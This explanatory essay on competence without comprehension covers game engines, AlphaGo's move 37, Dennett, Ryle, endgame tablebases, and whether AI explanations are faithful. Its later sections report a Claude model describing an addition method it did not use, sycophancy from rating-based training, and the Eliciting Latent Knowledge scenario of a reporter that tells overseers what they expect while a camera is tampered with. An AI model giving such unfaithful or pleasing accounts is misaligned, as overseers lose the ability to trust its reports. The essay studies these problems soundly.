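# Competence without comprehension and what it means for trusting AI explanations

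## Systems that outperform experts and give no reasons

Competence without comprehension is reliable success at a task without understanding why the method works. Some artificial intelligence (AI) programs may fit this description. Chess and Go programs beat the best human players, and AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins better than any biochemist could by reasoning alone. Yet the programs usually can't provide an explanation in human terms of why a given answer is right, and neither can their makers. People who want to learn from the answers, or to know when to distrust them, need more information than the answers provide.

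Board games are well suited to studying this problem because their rules are exact and nobody disputes who won. Human players have also spent centuries writing down what they think good play is, so researchers can compare a program's choices with a large body of human reasoning.

### Networks and ratings

Most of the strongest game programs now rely on a neural network, which is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. For chess, the input numbers encode which piece stands on which square, whose turn it is and who may still castle. The calculation runs in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The numbers that a layer produces for a given position are its activations. The weights start out random, and training rather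 than a programmer adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the output's error over a large set of examples. A large network has hundreds of millions of weights, and no single weight has a meaning that anyone could look up.

A network for chess or Go typically has two outputs, a policy that gives each possible move a probability and a value that estimates the result. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes the network in AlphaZero, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, as twenty blocks of layers in sequence. Each block adds its result to its input, and both outputs draw on the activations of the last block.

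Players and programs alike have an Elo rating, a number for playing strength. If A has the rating R_A and B has R_B, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the figures of one computer chess rating list for 19 April 2026: 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, two of the strongest engines, as chess and Go programs are called. The gap is 208 points. Since 208/400 is 0.52 and 10^(−0.52) is about 0.302, Stockfish's expected score is 1/1.302, or roughly 0.77. Over a hundred games that could mean 54 wins, 46 draws and no losses.

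Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players who have faced a common set of opponents under similar conditions. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives human ratings of roughly 500 for weak players and 3000 for the very strongest, but these can't be compared directly with engine ratings because people and top engines hardly ever play each other. The order of the top engines also changes with the version and the event. Monroe and colleagues report that Leela, using their newer kind of network, beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-engine knockout cup.

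### Three kinds of chess engine

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played by rules that people had written. According to its design slides from Hot Chips, a conference on processors, the aim was to build into the hardware every evaluation term (a score for one feature of a position, such as the safety of the king) from chess books, along with extra terms to counter the known weaknesses of computers. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the same scheme in the 2016 version of Stockfish, which evaluated a position as a weighted sum of its features. In an invented example, an extra pawn (+1.0), more active pieces (+0.3) and an exposed king (−0.6) would add up to +0.7.

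Such a sum is crude, so the program combines it with search. It tries each move, then each reply, and so on, scores the positions at the ends of these lines, and works backwards, assuming each side always picks the option best for itself. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning drops a line as soon as it can no longer affect the choice. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second on average.

A person can read every part of a chess engine like Deep Blue, but it chooses a move by comparing an enormous number of scores for positions many moves ahead. IBM's engineers could have printed all the arithmetic and still not given Kasparov an explanation he could use.

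AlphaZero dropped the readable ingredients. DeepMind gave it only the rules of chess, and it learned by playing against itself. To search for a move, it simulates many games from the position on the board. At each step, a simulation favours moves with few visits so far, a high policy probability and a high average value. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaZero's neural network estimates the result from there, and that estimate updates the average value of every move along the path, so later simulations visit good moves more often.

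After each game the program adjusts the network's weights so as to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the actual result (−1, 0 or +1) and v is the value the network predicted, so the first term penalises inaccurate predictions. The second term penalises differences between the network's policy p and π, the distribution over moves produced by the search. The last term keeps the weights θ small. Because search usually improves on the raw policy, the network is always being trained to match a slightly better player than itself, and as it improves, so does the search. Nothing in the formula rewards having a reason for a move or being able to state one. If the network came to represent king safety during training, it did so because that lowered the error, and researchers had to run separate experiments to find out which human concepts it represented.

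Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors, and then lost none of 100 games against it. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The same learning method also worked for Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

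Recent networks from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, play strongly without search. Monroe and colleagues trained theirs, with 191 million weights, on games that an earlier Leela had played using search, so it learned to produce in one pass roughly what a search would have found. They measured a rating of 2374 when the network played the move with the highest policy probability, and 2466 when it applied its value output to the position after each legal move and played the best one. Search still adds a great deal. For an older Leela network, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports ratings of 2292 from the policy alone and 2858 with 400 simulated games per move.

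People often say these searchless networks play at grandmaster strength, which is probably right, though the evidence is indirect. Leela's 2374 rating comes from a tournament among programs and isn't directly comparable to a human rating. In that tournament a searchless network from Google DeepMind scored 2299, and the same system had earlier reached 2895 in blitz (very fast) games on the chess site Lichess, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*. Leela's network is stronger, so it would presumably do at least as well on Lichess. There are few direct tests against people. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela network using only its policy won five games out of five, but against a single player rated a little over 2100, well below a grandmaster.

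### What an engine puts out

Someone who analyses a chess game with an engine sees a move, a numerical evaluation and a principal variation, which is the sequence of moves the engine calculates as best for both sides. The screen might show a bishop move, +0.8 and a dozen further moves.

The move needs explaining. The number ranks it against the alternatives but reduces everything about the position to one figure, and a player cannot use +0.8 in the next game. The principal variation comes closest to a reason, and sometimes it is one. If it ends in checkmate after three moves and the defender has no other legal replies, a reader can verify that the move wins. In a quieter position, it ends in another position with another unexplained number. It also leaves out the replies that the engine ranked lower, which are often the ones a human opponent will choose. Silver and colleagues published AlphaZero's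 principal variation from each of twelve popular openings, but a student could memorise all twelve and still not know how to respond when an opponent first deviates from them.

A chess teacher, by contrast, might tell a student to put the knight on a particular square because no enemy pawn can ever drive it away. The student can use that reason in thousands of other positions and can also see when it does not apply, for instance when a bishop can capture the knight.

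*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela's search gives more visits to moves with a higher policy probability or a better predicted outcome, and that the engine plays the move with the most visits. The literal cause of a move is therefore that the search visited it most often. That answer is accurate, but it applies to every move Leela has ever chosen this way, so it is useless for understanding any particular one. A network without search provides even less, since it has no principal variation to show. Monroe and colleagues call the behaviour of modern engines "opaque even to experts".

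### Move 37

The best-known case comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than the opponent. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Much like the later AlphaZero, AlphaGo used policy and value networks and a search, but DeepMind trained it on thousands of games by human experts before having it play against versions of itself.

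On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo, playing Black, made a "shoulder hit", placing a stone diagonally next to an enemy stone to press it towards the edge of the board. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, explains why the move was a shock in an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Go players learn to make a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Players usually consider that too high, because it gives the opponent too much secure territory underneath.

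Some onlookers thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* says one commentator double-checked the screens, and the radio station KVNF (2016) repeated a Korean newspaper's report that Lee left his seat. Marc Lanctot, who was watching with colleagues in the London office of DeepMind, AlphaGo's developer, told Dharna and colleagues that many in the room could not explain the move. Lucas Baker, the colleague narrating the game, paused and then tried to work out a rationale aloud. The group spent the next hour or two "discussing and rationalizing" what AlphaGo's plan might be. Their knowledge of Go and access to the program's design did not give them the reason for the move.

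Google announced that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Michael Redmond, the professional player who commentated on the match in English, told the American Go E-Journal that the figure came from a programmer who had dug through the files and found that the move lay at the very edge of the search, which had then promoted it. Redmond added that he still did not really understand the mechanics, but his account fits the procedure described above. A policy trained on human games assigned the move a tiny probability, the few simulations that tried it produced good results, and those results led the search to run more simulations of it.

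The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how unlike human play the move was, not how good it was, so a terrible move could score just as low. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), the match diary of DeepMind's chief executive, records that AlphaGo answered that move with a mistake.

People supplied explanations in words afterwards. Within a day, the Go software developer Anders Kierulf wrote in *AlphaGo Don’t Care* (2016) that move 37 made sense of two earlier and equally odd stones, moves 15 and 29, and that Black ended up with ten points of territory in that area. This is a good explanation of its kind because anyone can check it on the board. But Kierulf knew how the game had gone, and nothing in his argument shows that AlphaGo's calculation depended on those stones. Six months later, DeepMind published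 long commentaries by the professionals Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang that included AlphaGo's assessments during play. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (Garlock, 2016) includes a sample remark, "it is clear from AlphaGo's data that it prefers White", which puts the value output into a sentence.

Baker and Fan (2017) later gave a broader account of AlphaGo's style in *Innovations of AlphaGo*. They credit the program with a masterly use of influence, the effect of stones on the area around them. They also say that influence cannot be measured exactly, and they discuss a game in which AlphaGo gave it away freely because, by their account, it could be neutralised there. This explanation may well be true of strong Go, but because it covers both taking influence and giving it up, it does little to help a student choose between them.

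Experts disagreed about how much the move had mattered. Demis Hassabis later called it critical to the win. Redmond thought the game was undecided until Lee played a few slack moves in the middle, while the Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk blamed errors that Lee made in overtime. There is firmer evidence that the move was good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzed the game with KataGo, a later Go engine that also gave no reasons for its choices. KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

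In 2016 people supplied all the explanations, and listeners could judge them as they would any commentator's. Dharna and colleagues point to newer models that produce English justifications for their moves, and a language model can now generate a fluent paragraph about any move an engine makes. This raises the question of whether anyone should believe the reasons such a system gives, or those another system gives on its behalf.

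## The difference between competence and comprehension

A system can give a true account of its reasons only if reasons played some part in producing its answer, and many systems succeed without having reasons. The phrase "competence without comprehension" comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) traces the idea to an 1868 attack on Charles Darwin by Robert Beverley, whom the paper lists as R. B. MacKenzie. Beverley complained that Darwin had put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of a wise creator, and that his whole theory came down to the claim that something can build a flawless machine without knowing how. Beverley thought this was absurd, but Dennett thinks it is an accurate summary of natural selection. Animals vary, the variants that work leave more offspring, and over many generations this produces eyes and wings, although nothing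 in the process has a plan for them.

Dennett finds the same idea in the work of Alan Turing. Before electronic machines, "computer" was a job title, and many human computers had degrees in mathematics. Turing noticed that a human computer's next step depends only on the symbols in view and the person's current state of mind. A clerk adding 7 and 5 needs only the rule for that pair of digits, which is to write 2 and carry 1. A machine that follows enough such rules does perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

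Dennett holds that comprehension is an effect of having many competences. Most people assume the reverse, that competence comes from comprehension, which is why, he told Big Think, they send their children to university.

### Reasons that nobody has

The caddis fly larva builds a sieve that catches food from flowing water. The sieve closely resembles a lobster trap, and each of its features has a good reason. People who make lobster traps can explain their reasons, but neither the larva nor natural selection represents the reasons for the sieve anywhere. Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales". A cuckoo chick, another of his examples, gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, and it doesn't need to know why this works.

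The same idea applies to game programs. If AlphaGo's move 37 was strong because it gave two earlier stones a purpose, that is a fact about the position, whether or not anything in the program represented it. A commentator who discovers this reason has learned something about Go but may not have learned anything about AlphaGo.

Dennett thinks comprehension comes in degrees. Computers already do many tasks involving discrimination, prediction and analysis, and he writes that as their competence grows, the claim that they comprehend nothing "sounds less and less persuasive". He adds that living cells are made of parts that aren't alive and understand nothing, and asks why comprehension alone couldn't arise from such parts. This is a good argument that comprehension can be built up gradually, but it doesn't show that any particular collection of competences amounts to comprehension, since a heart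 is also made of uncomprehending parts and understands nothing.

Dennett's book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) is more cautious about individual cases. Dennett (2018), in *Resumen de From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, summarizes its theme as that we must understand how and why minds evolved to understand what they are now. The book says we should credit animals with comprehension only when we can't explain their competence without it. It is similarly cautious about machines. According to The Economist's *How humans became intelligent*, Dennett expected computers to keep getting more competent but doubted that they would soon have genuine comprehension, because they lack autonomy and social practices.

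### The intentional stance

People still need a way to talk about a chess program before they have settled what it understands. Dennett proposes the intentional stance, one of three ways to predict what a thing will do. *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) describes all three. Someone taking the physical stance works from the laws of physics and the thing's material make-up, which is possible for anything but usually takes far too long. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and relies on what each part is for, so a person with a diagram of a chainsaw's moving parts doesn't need fundamental physics. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what an agent with its beliefs and desires ought to do.

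Chess computers were Dennett's favourite example for decades. Suppose a program has 30 legal moves. A person can rank them from best to worst and expect the program to play one of the top four, if they assume that it knows the rules, can see the board and wants to win. This works much better than guessing and requires no knowledge of the code.

Dennett calls anything that people can usefully predict in this way an intentional system. The label describes how well a way of predicting works, so a program can qualify without having a reason for any of its moves. The method also depends on the user's skill at working out which moves a rational player would choose. The spectators in Seoul assumed that AlphaGo wanted to win and knew how, but they still did not expect a shoulder hit on the fifth line. When an engine is much stronger than the observer, the observer can use the intentional stance to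 predict the result of the game very well, but the individual moves much less well.

### Skills that people cannot put into words

Like engines, people can do things well without being able to say how, but this similarity alone doesn't make engines another case of human skill. Two older ideas describe that human skill, and neither is quite the same as Dennett's idea of competence without comprehension.

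In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. He rejected the view that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then applying it. A person can consult a rule well or badly, so on that view consulting it intelligently would require consulting another rule first, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that intelligence can lie in the performance itself. But he did not count every reliable performance as intelligent. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark pays attention, corrects mistakes and is ready for surprises, whereas a person acting from habit repeats what worked before. Knowing how, in Ryle's sense, therefore includes some comprehension, which competence does not require.

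Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't express. His best-known example is the cyclist, who stays upright by steering towards the side on which the bicycle starts to fall. Most cyclists do this, but few can state the rule. Someone with tacit knowledge lacks only the words for it, whereas the caddis fly's sieve may involve no knowledge at all.

Philosophers often cite chick sexers, who sort day-old chicks into males and females at about a thousand an hour with very few errors and, according to the usual story, cannot say how. Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar tested this story in 1987. With an expert's help, they wrote a single page of instructions on what to look for, mainly whether one small structure bulges or is flat. Beginners who read the page improved from a little above chance to roughly the level of professionals on a set of photographs.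 A short explanation had been available all along, though photographs are easier than live chicks and the page did not give anyone the professionals' speed.

Strong chess players choose good moves in seconds, largely by recognising patterns. In a 1973 experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon, a master who saw a position from a real game for five seconds could reconstruct much more of it from memory than a beginner could, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Recognising a pattern doesn't give the player reasons for the move at the time. A master can usually find reasons afterwards by analysing the position, but people are often wrong about what caused their own choices.

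### Two tests

Speech is therefore a poor measure of comprehension, and philosophers have proposed better ones. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) ties explanation to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, a chess player who understands why a knight is strong on its square, rather than having only memorised that it belongs there, can say what would change if the opponent still had a pawn on the next file.

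Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2016) describes understanding as a set of abilities. A person who understands why something is true can follow an explanation of it, put it in their own words and draw the conclusion from the reason. They can also do this in similar cases, where the reason or the conclusion is a little different. Some of these abilities need language, but an experimenter could look for counterparts of others in a chess program by moving an enemy pawn and recording whether the program still puts its knight on the same square.

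### Perfect play from a table

Endgame tablebases are a hard case for both tests. A tablebase lists every position with a given small number of pieces and gives the result of each with best play by both sides. A program builds it backwards, starting with all the positions in which White has delivered checkmate. Next it finds every position from which White can reach one of those in a single move, and then every position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to a position already on the list. It repeats these two steps until it finds no new positions, then does the same for Black's wins. The remaining positions are draws. To play, a computer looks up the position after each legal move and picks the move with the best result. It plays these positions perfectly without a neural network or any estimate of king safety.

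Complete tables exist for chess positions with up to seven pieces. There are about 420 trillion positions with seven pieces and about 38,000 trillion with eight. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial eight-piece table that went online in 2025. It covers positions where at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's path. The table holds about 500 trillion positions and takes up 63 tebibytes (about 69 trillion bytes). These are 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in real games. Lichess does not expect full eight-piece tables any time soon.

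The longest forced wins are far beyond anything in human play. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives the records as 262 moves to checkmate with six pieces and 549 with seven. The longest known eight-piece win takes 584 moves, though Marc Bourzutschky, who found it, had worked through only some of the eight-piece endings. That figure counts moves to "conversion", when a capture or promotion leads to a simpler win, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. Bourzutschky prefers this measure because a few preliminary moves can inflate the count to checkmate. In the 549-move win, White promotes a pawn to a knight after six moves, and only then does the hard part begin. The seven-piece record by the conversion measure is 517 moves, which matches the 1,034 half-moves reported in Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*. Under tournament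 rules nearly all of these games would end in a draw, because a player can claim one after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

Grandmasters can't explain these wins any better than beginners can. In the 549-move win, the white king visits all but twelve squares of the board. The black king moves between the edges, the corners and the centre, and White does not seem to be driving it anywhere. After 400 moves Black's pieces look, if anything, freer than they did after 200, although White is 200 moves closer to mate.

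A tablebase does surprisingly well on Woodward's test. If the black king is moved one square to the left, the table has the correct result for the new position, as it does for every other arrangement of the same pieces. But it has no result for a position with an extra piece, or for a game in which knights move differently. Its correct answers can't show whether it can apply a reason to new cases, because they were already stored. The test is informative only when a system could not have stored the answers.

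The programmers know why the table's entries must be correct, which the table itself does not contain. Its backward construction amounts to a proof, so they have an excellent reason to trust a move even though they have no idea what the move is for.

People have been able to learn some of what tablebases contain. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a pioneer of tablebases, challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with a queen against a rook that the computer defended perfectly. Browne failed to win within fifty moves, studied the ending, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move of his next attempt. Tablebases have also changed what textbooks say about other endings. Experts had believed since 1851 that a knight could hold out against two bishops from a certain defensive set-up, but the tables showed that the bishops generally win, in at most 78 moves.

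### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. The machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with everything said so far, and produces the next line. A judge who talked to it for an hour would take it for an intelligent person. Block argued that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that whether behaviour is intelligent must therefore depend on how the system produces it.

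An obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. If a conversation runs to a thousand words and each word has only ten sensible continuations, there are 10^1000 possible conversations, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Block replied that the machine only has to be conceivable, because the argument is about what the word "intelligent" means. That seems right as a point about meaning, and a small working version of the machine now exists for chess endings.

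The size of the table matters for judging real systems, however. Chess has more than 10^44 legal positions, and the searchless Leela network described earlier has 191 million weights, too few to store a table of them. When it plays well in a position that has never occurred, it must be using some regularity that the position shares with others. This is evidence against pure lookup, but a person might not recognise that regularity as a reason.

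### Whether a short explanation must exist

A good short explanation can't exist for every possible game, although people who ask for an engine's reasons usually assume there is one to extract. Suppose a table marks each of N positions as a win, a draw or a loss. There are 3^N ways to fill it in, but explanations k bits long can pick out at most 2^k of them. If N is 420 trillion, the number of seven-piece chess positions, then 3^N is about 2^(670 trillion). A thick book of a million characters holds about 8 million bits, so almost none of the possible tables has an explanation that would fit in it.

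Unlike a random table, the actual chess table can be produced in full from the rules of chess and the backward method, which fit on a few pages. So each move in a 549-move win has a short explanation, but the explanation is always that the calculation confirms the move keeps the shortest path to mate. Like the statement that Leela's search visited a move most often, it applies to every position and doesn't help anyone understand a particular one.

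A chess student needs a reason that is short and quick to apply during a game, but such a reason may not exist. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that when chess is extended to larger boards, the time needed to compute perfect play grows exponentially with the board's width, so no quick rule can work for every size. Their theorem leaves open whether a convenient set of rules exists for the ordinary 64-square board.

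Zerilli recalls a distinction by the psychologist David Marr that fits the long wins well. Some phenomena can be explained by breaking them into parts, while others depend on so many simultaneous processes that their interaction is, in Marr's words, "its own simplest description". The 200 moves in which White appears to make no progress may be of the second kind. Or they may have a usable explanation that nobody has found, as chick sexing did before 1987. The tables are regular enough that the files described by Lichess need only about 1.1 bits per position to record distances that can run to hundreds of moves. But a compression program looks for repeated strings of numbers, which a player can't use.

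### From silence to a lack of understanding

Many people look at an engine that plays superbly and explains nothing, and conclude that it doesn't understand chess. Written out, the argument is:

1. The system succeeds reliably at its task.
2. It cannot explain why its answers are right.
3. Anything that understood why its answers were right could explain them.
4. Therefore the system does not understand why its answers are right.

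The conclusion follows from the second and third lines alone, so the logic doesn't need reliable success. The argument includes it because nobody would ask whether a bad player understood its good moves. Reliable success is also harder to establish than it looks, because a record of wins covers only the positions and opponents that came up. Some superhuman Go programs have lost to tactics that a decent amateur would see through. A tablebase is a rare exception, because its success on every case in its range is beyond doubt.

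Most engines can't explain themselves, but this is partly because a network that outputs only a policy and a value can't produce words. A brilliant player can't explain anything to an opponent who shares no language with them either. The network's activations might still contain something that works as a reason, and researchers could find it there. A tablebase can't contain hidden reasons, because anyone can read its entries, and they hold only results and distances.

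The claim that whatever understands can explain is the weakest step in the argument. Ryle's mountaineer and the chess master who chooses a move in three seconds are both counterexamples, unless one insists that they have only skill until they put their reasons into words. That reply is plausible for a cyclist but much less so for the chess master, who would choose differently if a relevant pawn moved. An explanation doesn't prove understanding either. Dennett observes that language can carry information down a chain of speakers who do not really understand what they are "parrotting". For example, a student can recite that a knight belongs where no pawn can attack it, and then put the knight on a square where a bishop takes it.

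John Searle reaches the same conclusion without the disputed step. In his 1980 Chinese room argument, a person who knows no Chinese follows written instructions for handling Chinese symbols so well that the answers look like a native speaker's. The person understands none of the Chinese, and Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. Critics reply that the person and the instructions together might understand Chinese even if the person alone doesn't. Dennett counts Searle among the "mind creationists", who in his view demand a miracle where a long series of small steps would do. If Searle is right, a program could apply a reason flawlessly in a thousand new positions and still not understand it. This matters for the philosophy of mind, but it doesn't help a chess player decide whether to rely on the program's reason in the next game.

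Here it is more useful to judge comprehension by whether a system uses a reason than by whether it can state it. A system comprehends a reason to the degree that its choices depend on that reason, so that it chooses differently when the reason no longer applies, even in positions it can't have stored. A chess master can meet this standard without saying a word. An endgame tablebase plays perfectly but can't meet it at all, because it only looks up stored results. We can't tell from AlphaZero's results alone whether it meets the standard, because that depends on what its network computes.

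## What makes an explanation worth trusting

A program can act on reasons it never states, and the explanation it gives can be fluent but have nothing to do with its choice. Someone who hears an explanation of a chess move therefore needs to find out whether its claims about the position are true, whether the stated reason caused the move, and whether they can use or check the explanation. An explanation can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

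### One knight move

Suppose a chess network that doesn't search is playing White and moves its knight to d5, in the middle of the board. Black has a king on e8 and a rook on a8. From d5 the knight can jump to c7, which nothing guards, and attack both, so Black would have to save the king and lose the rook. Black also has no pawn that could ever attack d5. An experimenter varies the position and finds that the network plays the move whenever the king and rook are on those squares, whether or not Black has such a pawn, and otherwise prefers a different move.

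A commentator might say that the knight is well placed because no pawn can drive it away. This explanation is correct, since it is true of the position, and a student can use it in other games. But it isn't faithful, because the network would have made the same choice even if a pawn could drive the knight away. The explanation that the knight threatens to jump to c7 is both correct and faithful.

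Now suppose Black's queen guards c7. The threat is gone, because the queen would take the knight, but the network might still respond to the familiar arrangement of king and rook and play the same move. "It threatens to win the rook" would then be faithful but false. A printout of every multiplication in the network would also be faithful, but nobody could use it. If the commentator said that the knight attacks Black's queen when it doesn't, the claim would be neither correct nor faithful, but anyone who knows how a knight moves could check and reject it.

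An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to the listener, so the same explanation can be plausible to one person and not to another. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which might convince a layperson even though a doctor would notice the flawed reasoning. Even a grandmaster is partly in the layperson's position when judging explanations of moves by a chess engine that plays better than every human.

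Which test matters most depends on what the listener wants. A student who wants to play better needs a correct explanation and can ignore where it came from. Someone deciding whether to rely on the network in an unusual position needs a faithful one, because the real cause of the network's moves determines where it will go wrong, as it did when the queen guarded c7. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is right for a doctor who needs to know whether a program reacted to a tumour or to a mark on the scan, but too strong for the student, who can look at the pawns and see that the reason holds.

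### How well people report their own reasons

People often give unfaithful explanations of their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

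In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example of a category that came to mind. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which was meant to make them more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

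Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord moving, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third acknowledged the hint, even after persistent questions. Among the rest, a psychology professor reported an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Some people had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which had helped no one, and all of them credited that hint instead.

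Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an onlooker would, rather than by observing the causes. These explanations are right when the real cause is also an obvious one. On this view, even an accurate explanation isn't evidence that the person observed the cause.

These experiments can't show how often people are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected mistakes. Critics reanalysed a related experiment and found that its participants did have some access to their reasons. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon later defended verbal reports as scientific data, particularly when people think aloud during a task. By that standard, a chess player's remarks during a game are better evidence of the player's thinking than an account given the next day.

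### How a Claude model adds two numbers

Language models have given similar accounts of themselves. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable approximation of the model from features, which are patterns in its activations that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They mapped how the features influenced one another, then tested the map by altering features in the original model.

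The model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a final digit of 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is a correct explanation of how to add, and anyone can check it or use it on another sum, but it doesn't describe the calculation the researchers found. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding during training. If so, the model gave the usual account of how such an answer comes about, which is roughly what Nisbett and Wilson think people do.

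The tracing method captures only part of what the network computes, so it can't rule out that the network carries digits in the part it misses. The finding is also limited to a model that answers immediately. If a model writes out the column sum first, those digits become part of its input and can affect the answer.

### Training a system to please its listener

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. One result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them, which Herrewijnen and colleagues name as a reason models' explanations of themselves sound so plausible. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a more basic problem that doesn't require flattery.

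"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. In one of them, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculation. The designers therefore add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

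People can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for them to know the answer. Two very different reporters would do well on these cases. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two agree in every simple case, but when someone has tampered with the camera, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

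Mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator, because training rewards matching those answers. If people get 2 cases in 100 wrong, a perfect direct translator matches 98 of the training answers, while a perfect human simulator reproduces both mistakes and matches all 100. If people make no mistakes, the two are tied, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would produce.

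Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that a human simulator would say yes, because the listener expects that answer. Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's activations, since a human simulator could ignore most of those changes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a reporter that uses the activations as random numbers to choose between stories that fit the video, so its answers would change with the activations without describing them.

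A chess program that learned to explain moves from club players' ratings would score highest by giving the explanations those players found most convincing. For most moves, these might also be the true explanations. But for a move like AlphaGo's fifth-line shoulder hit in Go, the true explanation might sound wrong and get a lower rating.

The vault thought experiment shows that we can't use a listener's approval to tell a truthful explanation from a convincing one when the listener can't judge the case. Because it is only a thought experiment, it doesn't show that any existing model is a human simulator. Chess may be harder than the vault in one respect. People already understand what it means for a diamond to be missing, but the cause of an engine's move may have no short description in human terms for a direct translator to give.

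### Whether explanations help predict behaviour

If a stated reason guides a system's answers, it should help people predict what the system will do in slightly different cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 language models. A model might read a description of a patient, say whether the patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other models then guessed what it would say about a similar patient who differed in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The experiment used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven data sets, on subjects including illness, income and moral dilemmas.

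The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A is the share of correct guesses with or without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of one third. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average.

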